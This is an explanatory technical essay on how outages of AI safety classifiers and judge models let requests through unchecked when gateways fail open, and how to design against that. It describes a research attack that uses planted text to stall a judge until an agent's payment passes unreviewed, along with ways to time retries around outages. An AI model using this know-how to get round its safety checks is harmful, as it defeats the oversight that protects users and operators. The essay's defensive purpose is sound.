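# Denial of service against AI safety gateways: how an unavailable check becomes a bypass, and how to design against it

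## Safety gateways and the services they depend on

A safety gateway is the component of an AI product that enforces safety decisions on what passes between users, models and tools. The gateway often sends this material for a decision to a classifier service, a separately running model or program that returns a verdict of allow or block.

This division of labour adds a component that can fail. The classifier service may crash, run slowly or reject requests because it is overloaded, and the gateway must still decide what to do with each request. If the gateway lets requests through unchecked, anyone who can disable the classifier can bypass it without having to fool it. Denial of service against a safety gateway can therefore threaten the system's safety, in addition to the usual threat to availability.

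### What a gateway checks

A gateway can check the prompt, the model's output and any tool call that the model proposes.

A check on the prompt looks for abuse and for jailbreak attempts, which are wordings meant to get a model to break its rules. Blocking a prompt saves money because the main model never has to run, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* points out. A check on the output catches harmful answers to prompts that looked innocent. Some products screen only the prompt or only the output, while others screen both. Microsoft's content filter for models on its Azure cloud, for example, runs both through a set of classifiers.

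An agent is a model connected to tools, which are programs it can run to read a file, send an email or move money. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and supplies the details. Tool calls raise the stakes because they have effects outside the conversation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews shell commands, web fetches and other risky calls before the company's coding agent runs them. Because a web page or file can carry planted instructions (a prompt injection), a separate probe scans what the tools return and attaches a warning to suspicious text.

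Claude Code used to ask users by default to approve such actions one at a time. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from August the classifier would do this instead for new sessions on several plans. In the company's own study, 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers who met a planted dangerous command caught it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. A product that makes this change gets better checks but depends more on one service.

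### Rules, classifiers and judges

The check that uses the least compute is a fixed rule, such as a list of permitted tools or a limit on payments. It can run inside the gateway, gives the same answer for the same input, and takes almost no time. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed safety checks for simulated household robots, and the one built only from rules added 0.00 seconds per task. However, rules fail on cases their author did not foresee.

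A small classifier is a model trained only to label text. What counts as small varies widely. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built the classifier in *Reflex-Guard* around a model with 33 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) timed guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which took 50 to 90 milliseconds per check. Models of that size normally need a graphics processor, but *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) examines classifiers light enough for ordinary processors.

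A judge is a language model that reads a written policy and decides whether a case violates it. It can weigh context, such as whether the customer really asked for a payment, but it is the slowest and most expensive option. Language models produce text a piece at a time, so a judge that writes out its reasoning takes longer the more it writes, and how much it writes varies from case to case. In *RealGuard* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter guard model that reasons in writing took 792 milliseconds, compared with 57 for a model of the same size that does not. The spread was wider among the robot checks that Wang and colleagues timed. Designs that made a single call to a fine-tuned guard model added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task, while designs that called general language models repeatedly added 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

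Products combine these checks. Claude Code first checks each tool call against a fixed list of harmless tools, then runs a fast yes-or-no filter, and uses written reasoning only for calls the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and adding the reasoning step cut that to 0.4%.

A safety check can also run without a separate service that could become unavailable. In *Harmful Intent*, a probe that read the main model's internal activations added about 4 milliseconds when it shared that model's run.

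Published times of this kind are best treated as lower bounds. Artificial Analysis timed guard models on one request at a time, and so did Ahmed and colleagues. Neither measured how long a check takes when thousands of requests queue for the same processors, the condition that matters for denial of service.

### One request through a bank's agent

In this example, a bank's support agent can read accounts, draft messages and send payments. A customer asks it to pay a plumber's £240 invoice and draft a note telling the plumber that the money is on its way. The timings below are illustrative. They are close to the published figures, but no bank supplied them.

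| Step | Check | Time | What waits for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt arrives | Small classifier | 60 ms | The agent's first tool call |
| The agent asks to read the account | Fixed rule: own account, read only | Under 1 ms | The read |
| The agent asks to send £240 | Fixed rule on the amount, then a judge | 1,500 ms | The payment |
| The agent writes the note and its reply | Small classifier | 60 ms | The text on the customer's screen |

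Run one after another, the checks take about 1.6 seconds, and the judge accounts for more than nine-tenths of that. The bank can let the main model start work while the classifier checks the prompt, so the classifier's 60 milliseconds add no delay for the customer as long as the gateway holds back the first tool call until the classifier has finished. The judge's time is harder to overlap with other work, because the judge cannot start until the agent has proposed the payment, and the payment cannot be sent until the judge has finished.

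Chat products commonly show an answer while the model is still writing it. If a gateway checks the whole reply first, the customer sees nothing until the check finishes. The alternative is to release the text in segments. In streaming mode, Microsoft's filter returns segments as the model completes them and stops when it detects content it should filter, but by then the customer may have read the earlier segments. This hardly matters for a note to a plumber, but a payment can't be sent in segments.

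With review after the fact, the gateway lets the action happen without waiting and keeps a record, which a classifier or a person reads later. If the classifier is down for ten minutes, the review falls ten minutes behind and no customer notices. The bank could reasonably treat drafts this way, since the customer reads a draft before sending it. It would not suit payments, because the review would find a mistake only after the money had gone.

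### When no verdict arrives

The glossary entry *denial of service (DoS)* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term as preventing authorized access to resources or delaying time-critical operations. It adds that time-critical "may be milliseconds or it may be hours", depending on the service. Delay matters as much as access for a gateway, because a gateway cannot wait forever. Its builders set a timeout, the longest it will wait for an answer. If the bank gives the judge two seconds, a correct verdict that takes five seconds arrives too late to use, just as if the judge had crashed.

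This makes the slowest responses more important than the typical ones. Tail latency is the response time of the slowest small share of requests, such as the slowest 1 in 100. With its simplest classifier, the system that Ahmed and colleagues built had a median response time of 41 milliseconds and a mean of 53, but the slowest 1 in 100 requests took 326 milliseconds or more. They measured only 100 requests, so the 326-millisecond figure rests on one or two of them. If it held up in a larger sample, a 300-millisecond timeout would leave at least 1 check in 100 unanswered even without an attack.

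The chance of a slow check also grows with the number of checks. If each call to a classifier service independently has a 1 in 100 chance of being slow, a request that makes *n* calls has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of at least one slow call. That chance is about 3% for the plumber's payment, which makes three calls, and 18% for a longer session with 20 calls. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) makes the same point about large web services, where even rare slowdowns affect a significant fraction of all requests.

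Besides timing out, the classifier service may return an error, refuse the request because of load, or send a reply that the gateway cannot read. In each case the gateway has no verdict, meaning no usable decision on the request. The guard models that Artificial Analysis tested answer in different formats, including compact JSON (a structured text format) and bare yes-or-no scores, and software has to convert each answer into "safe" or "unsafe". If a model departs from its expected format, the software cannot make that conversion.

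A wrong verdict is a different failure from a missing one. When Anthropic ran its full check on 52 recorded actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier was running but allowed 17% of them. Better training might fix that, but it wouldn't help when the classifier returns no verdict.

The gateway's failure policy determines what it does when it has no verdict. A fail-open policy lets the request through, as Microsoft documents for its content filter, and a fail-closed policy blocks it. An unchecked request is one that goes through without a verdict from a required check. Electric door locks involve the same choice, since a lock that opens when the power fails lets people escape a fire but can also let thieves in.

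### Hard and soft dependencies

Reliability engineers classify a system's components by what happens when they become unavailable. A component is a hard dependency if the system loses a stated property, such as service or safety, without it. It is a soft dependency if the system keeps that property, perhaps at lower quality. The standard advice is to turn hard dependencies into soft ones where possible. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* gives the example of a shop's landing page, which should still show everything else when it loses a data source such as personal recommendations. It also advises that when a monitoring service is intermittently unavailable, it is often best to continue operating as normal.

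Both examples are about keeping a service running. The bank also needs to ensure that no payment leaves without a verdict. To an engineer thinking about uptime, the judge looks much like monitoring, since it slows down every payment and adds no feature that a customer asked for. So the engineer gives it a short timeout and lets payments through when it does not answer. The judge is now a soft dependency of the serving path, the chain of steps that completes a customer's request, but it is still a hard dependency for the bank's safety. This mismatch creates the bypass, and each half of it can look sensible to the team responsible.

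The AWS guidance can also support a fail-closed policy. It advises teams to decide on a component's core function and which requirement should give way when the system cannot meet them all. For payment processing, it suggests that consistency might matter more than availability. A bank that defined the core function as "send payments that a check has approved" could follow this guidance and hold payments whenever the check is unavailable.

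Suppose the judge is available 99.9% of the time, which leaves about 43 minutes without it in a 30-day month. If the serving path also treats the judge as a hard dependency, payments stop for those 43 minutes. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) gives the general rule in its subtitle: a service is only as available as the sum of its dependencies. Under this design, an attacker who knocks out the judge causes an outage in which customers cannot pay their bills, but no unchecked payment leaves the bank.

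If the serving path treats the judge as a soft dependency, payments continue when the judge is down. The uptime chart for the month looks perfect, although 43 minutes of payments went out unchecked. When the failures are accidental, most of those payments are honest, but an attacker who can cause a failure can have a fraudulent payment ready to send during it.

Safety depends less on the judge when other controls enforce the same property. If the bank's payment system separately asks customers to confirm every new payee by phone, then "no money goes to a new payee without the customer's consent" still holds when the judge is unavailable, and letting requests through is much less dangerous. An assessor therefore has to write down the safety property first, check whether it would still hold without the classifier, and then do the same for service.

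## How an unavailable check becomes a bypass

By 1998, companies around the world were running network intrusion detection systems, which read a copy of the traffic on a network and raise an alarm when it resembles an attack. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, asked what happens when such a system receives more traffic than it can process. Because the system only reads a copy, the traffic keeps flowing if the system crashes or runs out of memory, but the alarms stop.

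*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* compares a passive monitor with a firewall, which decides what traffic may enter a network. If a firewall lets everything in after a crash, anyone who can crash it can bypass it, so good firewalls cut the network off when they crash. A passive monitor cannot do this, so the paper describes it as "inherently fail-open". The attacker then tries to make the monitor fail while the machines behind it stay reachable. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular products of the time and found all four vulnerable.

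The monitor also tends to run out of resources before the machines it protects. Each machine handles only its own traffic, but the monitor has to process the traffic for all of them and predict how each will handle it. A classifier service shared by many users has a similar problem. A safety gateway has one advantage over those monitors because it sits in the request path, so its builders can choose what happens when the check fails.

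### Missing verdicts and three other problems

Ptacek and Newsham distinguished attacks on a monitor's accuracy, which make it report the wrong thing, from attacks on its availability, which stop it from working. The same distinction applies to safety gateways. In an evasion, the gateway checks a request and wrongly allows it, while in an outage bypass the request gets through without a verdict. If the gateway keeps good records, an operator can tell the two apart afterwards, because an evasion is logged as an ordinary allow and an outage bypass as a timeout or an error.

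Some requests never reach the classifier. Suppose the bank's gateway sends every use of the payment tool to the judge, but the agent can also set up a standing order through another tool that nobody connected to the gateway. Money can then leave without a verdict even when every service is working, so an attacker who finds this gap does not need to cause an outage.

*LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025) shows that attackers can also make a safeguard block harmless requests. This attack denies service to users, but the gateway still gets a verdict on each request and lets nothing harmful through.

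| Problem | What the classifier does | What happens to the request | Where the repair lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing verdict | Returns nothing usable | It goes through if the gateway fails open | Failure policy, capacity and backups |
| Evasion | Returns allow for a harmful request | It goes through | A more accurate classifier |
| Missing coverage | Never receives the request | It goes through | Connecting the route to the gateway |
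| Forced false alarm | Returns block for a harmless request | The gateway blocks it | A classifier that is harder to trigger by mistake |

### The argument in five premises

The argument that an outage can become a bypass has five premises:

1. The product's safety rests on a separate check.
2. An attacker can cause a missing verdict on the request that matters, or wait for one.
3. The gateway treats a missing verdict as allow.
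4. The model or tool behind the gateway would do the harm.
5. Nothing later catches the harm in time.

If all five are true, a harmful request gets through and does damage. A defender needs to make only one of them false. The answers differ by action, so the bank has to go through the list separately for payments, account lookups and drafts. The defence also has to work during the outage, so it can't be a second control that calls the same classifier service.

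### When safety rests on the check

Many products have several controls, so losing one may not matter much. For example, the bank's phone confirmation for new payees would still stop a payment to a fraudster while the judge was down.

In some products, though, the developer deliberately relies on the check for safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on safety tests published in June, describes one model released in two forms with the same parameters. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other areas, and gave a small group of vetted partners access to Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the same arrangement.

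Anthropic screens all of Fable 5's traffic for cyber misuse with a probe of the model's activations, then sends whatever the probe flags to a separate classifier model. If the probe is computed while the main model runs, it is available whenever the model is. If the classifier went down, an operator with this design could block the flagged traffic and keep serving the rest.

The defence at this point is to enforce the safety property with a second, independent mechanism, such as a payment limit that the payment system applies without relying on the judge.

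### Getting a missing verdict at the right moment

An outage helps an attacker only if it stops the check and leaves the rest of the product running. A crude attack, such as a flood of traffic, could take down the gateway or the main model along with the classifier, and then no request would go through. The attacker also has to get a harmful request to the gateway while the classifier is down.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that one attack can meet both conditions. Text planted in material that an agent reads can make a judge reason for so long that its verdict comes too late. The delay can fall on the action the attacker cares about, while the agent keeps running.

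In one experiment, an agent attempted ten tasks in a mock online shop with and without the attack. Without the attack, the check took 1.28 seconds per step on average and never timed out. Under attack, with a gateway that allowed any action still waiting for its check after 30 seconds, 17 checks timed out. Ten of these were in one 11-step checkout task, in which the agent filled in payment details and submitted the transaction without review. The agent completed six of the ten tasks under attack and five without it, so a team that watched only the completion rate would not have noticed a problem.

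This experiment connects a deliberately caused timeout to an unreviewed payment. But the payment was part of the assigned task, in a shop the researchers had built, so the result doesn't show an agent doing harm. Zhou and colleagues also state, without giving a count, that an exhausted judge passed malicious content it would normally block in a test with several cooperating agents. Elsewhere they more cautiously call the step from outage to bypass "a plausible consequence of fail-open guardrail designs".

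Attackers who can't cause an outage can wait for one, which they may notice from a public status page or a change in how quickly the product replies. Defenders can therefore make outages less likely but can't expect to eliminate them. Reserving capacity for each customer limits how much one attacker's load affects the others. Capping the length of a judge model's output saves computing time but doesn't solve the problem alone, because a judge that reaches the cap before its conclusion also gives no verdict.

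### When no verdict counts as allow

A fail-closed policy prevents this bypass. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the shop test with a gateway that blocked actions after a 30-second timeout, none of the timed-out actions went ahead. However, the gateway blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks instead of five, so an attacker could still stop the agent from working by delaying the judge.

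Several research designs for robots and industrial plants accept that ordinary work will stop when the safety check is unavailable. The framework in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) halts all of a robot's actions if the layer that checks them crashes, although a sudden halt may itself cause failures in time-critical work. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) reduces this problem by letting the robot take a short list of emergency actions, such as stopping or asking a person for help, when the checker is unavailable. Every ordinary action needs the checker's approval, and the checker sits on the mandatory path to the robot's motors so that commands can't bypass it after a crash. An attacker who disabled this checker would gain access only to the emergency actions.

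A gateway can also fail open without anyone having chosen that policy. Suppose its program blocks a request only if the classifier returns "block". If the classifier times out or returns an error message or an unreadable reply, the request goes through. If the program instead allows a request only when the classifier returns "allow", all three failures block it. One guard for desktop agents that Zhou and colleagues examined can work this way. When a reply is cut off before its final answer, the software records the action as not safe.

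Treating a check that could not run as a separate result is safer still. In the robot system of *AGM* (2026), a fault in the verification service returns a special marker that is neither a yes nor a no, and the robot holds and asks again after a pause. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), the control software for a simulated chemical plant ends the control cycle after a timeout or a broken connection and logs it as failed. Both designs give operators a record of how often the check was unavailable.

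None of this shows how well such designs work under attack. The *AGM* experiments, for example, excluded every run that had a service fault, so their results don't measure how the robot responds to one. An assessor should cause each type of failure in a test system and observe what the gateway does, rather than rely on the written policy.

### When the model or tool would do the harm

An unchecked harmful request does little damage if the main model would refuse it anyway. Anthropic's tests support this objection. They gave its models harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages and measured how often the responses were harmless. The rate was 97.09% for Mythos 5 without deployment safeguards and 96.94% for Fable 5 with its classifiers active. The gap is smaller than the margin of error, so losing the classifiers would have made no measurable difference on this test.

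The cybersecurity tests gave a very different result. In one, Anthropic gave models known crashes from Firefox 147 and asked for a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to take control of software. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced one in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%). Claude Opus 4.8, the older model to which Fable 5 hands over flagged requests on most interfaces, did so in 8.8%. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the computer, so an attack on an ordinary user would be harder. Still, Mythos 5 wrote the exploits even though it has the same trained refusals as the public version.

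The two results are consistent because the tests used different kinds of requests. The first used single prompts that clearly broke the rules, which training handles well. The second involved exploit development, which has legitimate uses because defenders write exploits to learn which flaws matter. A model trained to help defenders will often help an attacker who asks for the same thing, and developers use classifiers partly to restrict such requests.

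Attackers can also get around a model's trained refusals. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tries to get a target model to complete short cyber tasks, splitting them into smaller steps when it gets blocked. It completed most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, which has no blocking safeguards against cyber misuse, but only 5% with Fable 5. The models differ in other ways, so Fable 5's classifiers may not account for the whole drop. Still, the Opus 4.6 result suggests that trained refusals would not stop a persistent attacker for long during an outage.

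Tools usually offer even less resistance. A payment tool has no safety training and carries out any valid instruction. The agent's model might decline to send the instruction, but a planted message can mislead it about what the customer wants. The usual defence is to restrict what the tool can do. If the bank gives the agent a login that can pay only existing payees, up to £500 a day, an unchecked request can't transfer a customer's whole balance to a stranger.

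### When something later catches it

Some harmful tasks take long enough that a later check can stop them if an earlier one is unavailable. In another Anthropic test, which asked for exploits against part of the Chrome browser, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The classifier decides whether to block a conversation, so if it returns no verdict on the tenth turn, the check on the eleventh may still cover that turn. An attacker would probably need an outage lasting much of the session to finish such a task unchecked.

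A £240 payment takes a single tool call, so the judge gets one chance to stop it. The value of a later control then depends on whether the bank can undo the action. It may be able to recall a payment if it acts quickly, but it can't take back an account number that a stranger has already read.

A defender can make time for a late check by delaying the action. If the bank holds every payment to a new payee for an hour, staff or the recovered classifier can review the unchecked ones before the money leaves. The hold has to last longer than the outage plus the time needed to clear the backlog. A one-hour hold can therefore cover a 20-minute outage, but the bank may still lose money in one that lasts all afternoon.

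### How much retrying helps an attacker

Attackers can try more than once. As with slow checks, if each attempt has an independent chance *p* of going unchecked, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts goes unchecked is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.1%, that chance is about 1% for ten attempts, 9.5% for 100, and 63% for 1,000. It reaches 95% at about 3,000 attempts, which a script could send in minutes if nothing limits it.

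This makes availability especially important for classifiers that are hard to fool. Anthropic and the testing company Gray Swan paid members of the public to try to break safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and about 100,000 attempts produced two successes. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would have about a 2% chance of fooling the safeguards, compared with a 63% chance of hitting a missing verdict in the example above. The gap is probably smaller for skilled attackers. Testers from the UK's AI Security Institute got Fable 5's safeguards to pass single questions about offensive hacking within a few hours, although they had not reliably completed long tasks by the release.

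The retry formula assumes that requests fail independently. Real failures cluster because many requests depend on the same service, so a slowdown affects all of them. When Zhou and colleagues had several agents share one judge, a single slow check occupied it for more than 12 minutes, and the other agents waited 113 to 146 seconds. With the 30-second timeout from the shop test, all of those agents' checks would have timed out without a verdict.

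Suppose the judge's 0.1% downtime, about 43 minutes a month, all falls in one outage and the gateway fails open. The attacker's chances then depend almost entirely on timing:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one goes unchecked |
|---|---|
| 1,000, if each fails independently | 63% |
| 1,000 in a ten-minute burst at a random time | About 0.12% |
| 1,000 spread evenly over the month | Practically 100% |
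| One, sent when the attacker knows the judge is down | Practically 100% |

The burst almost always misses the outage, but if it falls entirely inside it, all 1,000 attempts go unchecked. With even spacing, the attempts are about 43 minutes apart, which is also the length of the outage, so one of them lands in it. The first three rows each average about one unchecked attempt. The independent formula therefore overstates the risk from a blind burst and understates the risk from a patient or well-informed attacker.

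Failures can also cluster on particular requests. If a very long document makes the judge exceed its timeout once, it will probably do so again, so repeated attempts with that document are not independent. The chance of a missing verdict may be close to 100% for that document, even though the average over all traffic is 0.1%. In the shop test, more than half of the timeouts occurred on a tenth of the tasks.

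A monthly average of missing verdicts can hide both patterns. An operator learns more from the length of each outage, the number of risky actions that went through during it, and a breakdown by account and type of request. Retrying also leaves evidence. If 0.1% of verdicts are missing, an attacker typically collects hundreds of blocks before the first success. Suspending an account after ten blocked attempts cuts the chance of success per account to about 1% if the failures are independent. Suspension won't stop an attacker who waits for the judge to go down before sending anything.

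## How a classifier service becomes unavailable

An attacker can cause some classifier outages but has to wait for others, depending on the cause. Network faults between the gateway and the classifier are mostly accidental, and outsiders can trigger only some of them. Outsiders can more easily exhaust the classifier's capacity, because every user request adds to its load.

### Failures between the gateway and the classifier

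To get a verdict, a gateway has to look up the classifier's address, open a connection, confirm that it has reached the right service, and show that it has permission to use that service. If any of these steps fails, the gateway gets no verdict, even if the classifier is working.

| Cause | What the gateway observes | Can an outsider cause it? | Standard protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed name lookup | A "name not found" error, or no answer | Rarely, by flooding the company that hosts the address records | A second address provider, and reuse of the last working address |
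| No free connection | A refused connection, or a wait that ends in a timeout | Yes, with requests that take a long time to check | Separate connections for each classifier, and a limit on waiting |
| Expired certificate or credential | The same immediate error on every check | No | Automatic renewal, and an alarm weeks before expiry |
| Traffic flood | Slow or broken connections, then timeouts | Yes, if the classifier is on the public internet | Upstream filtering, or a private endpoint |
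| Provider's regional outage | Server errors or timeouts on everything in the region | Very rarely | A second copy in another region |

The domain name system (DNS) translates a service's name into its numeric address. In October 2016 attackers flooded Dyn, a company that ran DNS for many large websites, and many users could not reach Twitter even though Twitter's own servers were working. Gateways usually store an address for some minutes after looking it up, so checks may start to fail well after the DNS fault begins, and on some gateway machines before others.

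Connections can run out even when the network is healthy. A gateway typically keeps a fixed pool of open connections to the classifier and uses one for each check in progress. By Little's law, the average number in use equals the number of checks per second multiplied by the seconds each check takes. At 100 checks a second and 60 milliseconds each, the gateway needs six connections. If the checks slow to two seconds, it needs 200. A pool of 50 could then complete only 25 checks a second, and the other 75 would time out without reaching the classifier. The classifier would have no record of them, so an operator needs to count them at the gateway.

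An expired certificate can cause an avoidable outage, and a hasty repair can make the problem worse. The gateway uses the certificate to verify that it is connected to the real classifier. If someone turns off certificate checking to restore service, the gateway will accept a forged "allow" from any machine that can impersonate the classifier.

Traffic floods are the classic form of denial of service. A private endpoint accepts connections only from the operator's own network, so a flood can't reach the classifier directly. Requests that come through the gateway can still overload it. The gateway forwards a check for every prompt it accepts, and an agent session with 20 tool calls needs at least 20 more checks, so a limit on prompts per minute doesn't by itself limit the number of checks.

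A regional outage affects everything a provider runs in one place. On 3 September 2026, an outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, contributed to a failure of its Grok model that lasted about three and a half hours for some services, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). If the bank runs its gateway, main model and judge in the same region, all three probably stop together and no payment goes out. If only the judge is in the failed region, the agent can keep proposing payments while the judge is down. A second copy elsewhere helps, as long as no single event disables both.

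### Using up the classifier's capacity

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, uses the term "unbounded consumption" for the risk that an application lets users conduct "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", or runs of the model (*LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*). This can cause denial of service, slow responses and ruinous bills. The entry was last of the ten on the 2025 list. OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August, and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists unbounded consumption sixth.

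The 2025 entry recommends timeouts, limits on input size, request rates and queued actions, and graceful degradation (keeping part of the service running under heavy load). It doesn't cover what should happen when the overloaded model is a safety check.

The simplest way to exhaust a classifier's capacity is to send it many requests. A hosted classifier can also become unavailable while its computers still have spare capacity, because providers usually limit how many requests or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each account may use per minute. They immediately refuse checks beyond that limit.

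Suppose the bank's quota is 6,000 checks a minute and its customers need 4,800. If an attacker adds 3,200, the total rises to 8,000 and the provider refuses a quarter of the checks. Unless the bank divides the quota among its customers, honest customers lose about a quarter of their checks too. Another team at the bank could cause the same problem by running a large batch job on the same account.

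A classifier has to process the whole text, so checking a 50-page document takes roughly 50 times as much computing capacity as checking a single page. For most current language models, the computation eventually grows faster than the length of the text, because the model compares each token with those before it. Splitting the document into pieces avoids this faster growth but requires more checks.

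A judge that writes out its reasoning requires extra processing, and the amount doesn't depend on the input's length. For instance, the planted text that Zhou and colleagues tested worked by prolonging the judge's reasoning. A gateway can measure the size of an input before sending it to the judge, but it can't determine in advance how much the judge will write.

A classifier service can also run out of memory. Its graphics processor has to hold the model and a working record of each request in progress, and that record grows with every token. A few very long requests can fill memory that would have held dozens of short ones. Other requests then wait or fail, even if the processor has spare computing capacity. A single customer can therefore crowd out the rest while staying within a limit on the number of requests.

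Exhausted capacity is a common cause of real incidents. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analysed 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs language models, including models that classify text. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the models. Another 20% came from faulty machines and other infrastructure problems, and 16% from wrongly configured models. Timeouts accounted for 40% of the engine failures and exhausted resources for 29%, so the two together caused about four in ten of all the incidents.

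Two of their cases show how overload looks from outside the service. In one, traffic bursts and requests with unusually demanding settings overwhelmed image and reasoning models, which then returned errors, refusals and timeouts. The engineers capped the amount of queued work, limited those settings and throttled individual clients. In the other, the front end timed out on long requests that the model later completed. Under load, speech models on the same platform also sometimes produced malformed output that other software couldn't read. Overload can therefore cause every kind of missing verdict.

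The cause is hard to tell from the error code. In 74% of the incidents the platform returned code 500, which means only that something went wrong on the server. Code 429, for too many requests, appeared in 3%. A gateway that treats only 429 as a sign of overload would miss most overloads.

### A queue close to its limit

A classifier service starts to miss deadlines before it reaches full capacity. In M/M/1, the simplest standard model of a queue, a single server handles requests in order of arrival. If the server can complete μ requests a second and λ arrive, the share that misses a deadline of *t* seconds, including the wait, is e^(−(μ − λ)*t*).

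Consider a service that completes 100 requests a second on average, with a gateway that waits 0.5 seconds for each verdict:

| Arrivals per second | Average response time | Share that times out |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 ms | 0.005% |
| 90 | 100 ms | 0.7% |
| 95 | 200 ms | 8% |
| 99 | 1 second | 61% |

Increasing arrivals from 80 to 95 a second adds only 19% more traffic but multiplies the share of timeouts by about 1,800. The average response time at 95 is still well below the timeout, so a dashboard that shows only averages would look normal while one check in 12 timed out. If honest traffic already brings the service to 80 or 90 requests a second at the busiest time of day, an attacker needs to add only a modest amount to cause this.

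The model rests on several assumptions:

- Requests arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate.
- Processing times vary randomly around an average of 10 milliseconds, following an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare.
- The queue can grow without limit.
- The server finishes every request, including those the gateway has given up on.
- The gateway doesn't retry.
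- The load lasts long enough for the queue to settle, which takes several minutes at 99 arrivals a second.

The percentages are only illustrative, but the steep rise near full capacity is typical of queues. A service with many processors can run closer to its limit before queues build up, and one that discards abandoned requests wastes less work. But real traffic comes in bursts, which make queues build up sooner, and gateways that retry after a timeout add load when the service is already slow.

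Above 100 arrivals a second, the queue keeps growing. At 120 a second, it grows by 20 requests a second and reaches 50 after 2.5 seconds. Clearing 50 requests takes the server half a second, so from then on nearly every new check times out. If the burst ends after a minute and traffic returns to 80 a second, the server still has 1,200 requests waiting and reduces the backlog by only 20 a second, so checks keep timing out without a verdict for almost another minute. During that time incoming traffic looks normal, so an operator who checks only the current request rate won't see why the classifier is failing.

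### When a few requests cost far more

The calculation so far has assumed that processing times for all requests fall within the same range. If 1% of requests take 50 times as long as normal, the average processing time becomes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.49 times the normal amount. Total load rises by 49% although the number of requests stays the same. A service running at 80% of capacity would then need 119%, so its queue would grow until requests failed. At 80 requests a second, the slow 1% is less than one request a second, which is unlikely to trigger a limit based on request counts.

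Slow requests delay the requests queued behind them, even when the service has spare capacity. The average wait before the server starts on a request is λE[*S*²] / 2(1 − ρ), where λ is the arrival rate, E[*S*²] is the average of the squared processing time and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. Squaring gives the slowest requests a very large weight. At 50 requests a second, the ordinary service above is busy half the time and the average wait is 10 milliseconds. If 1% of the requests take 50 times as long on average, with the same relative variation around each average, the server is still busy only about 75% of the time, but the average wait rises to about 510 milliseconds, which exceeds the half-second timeout even before processing time is added.

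Makers of network intrusion detectors faced this problem 20 years ago. *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS* (Smith, Estan and Jha, 2006) studied Snort, a widely used open-source detector that compares traffic with a list of rules. Some rules had several conditions that could each match at many places in a packet. Snort tried the combinations one after another and repeated comparisons that had already failed. In the worst case, the work grew as *n*ᵏ, where *n* is the packet's length and *k* the number of such conditions. Certain packets took up to 1.5 million times as long to inspect as ordinary traffic. In a live test, Snort missed 300 intrusions while it was processing a slow stream of these packets. A public record of the flaw (GCVE, 2007) calls the result a "detection outage".

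The repair was to record failed comparisons so that Snort didn't repeat them, a technique called memoization. With this and other optimizations, the slowest attack packets took less than ten times as long to process as average traffic, and Snort detected all 300 intrusions under the same attack. The change increased Snort's memory use by less than 0.1% and didn't change what the rules matched.

Smith and colleagues found two other repairs inadequate. Adding hardware is expensive when an attacker can multiply the work with almost no effort. Stopping any inspection that runs too long keeps the detector fast but creates lapses in detection, just as a timeout does in a gateway that fails open.

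Operators of a safety gateway should test the classifier on the accepted inputs that require the most computation, then reduce the gap between those and ordinary inputs. Memoization helps only partly, because a classifier service can store its work on text that many requests share, such as the judge's written policy, but the judge's reasoning about each new case still has to be computed. Services usually limit the size of the input before the check begins instead, and count each customer's usage in tokens or processing time rather than requests. The gateway then has to block whatever exceeds the limit, because an input that is too long to check would otherwise pass through unchecked.

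### How often hosted models fail

A bank that uses a hosted language model as its judge is exposed to the provider's outages. The table below compares older and newer figures. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) calculated the older figures from the status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* took the newer ones from the providers' status pages on 4 September 2026.

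| Service | Average to August 2024 | 90 days to 4 September 2026 | Downtime per 30 days at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 99.82% | 99.94% | 26 minutes |
| ChatGPT | 99.66% | 99.64% | 2.6 hours |
| Anthropic's API | 99.92% | 99.5% | 3.6 hours |
| Claude's chat service | 99.84% | 99.4% | 4.3 hours |

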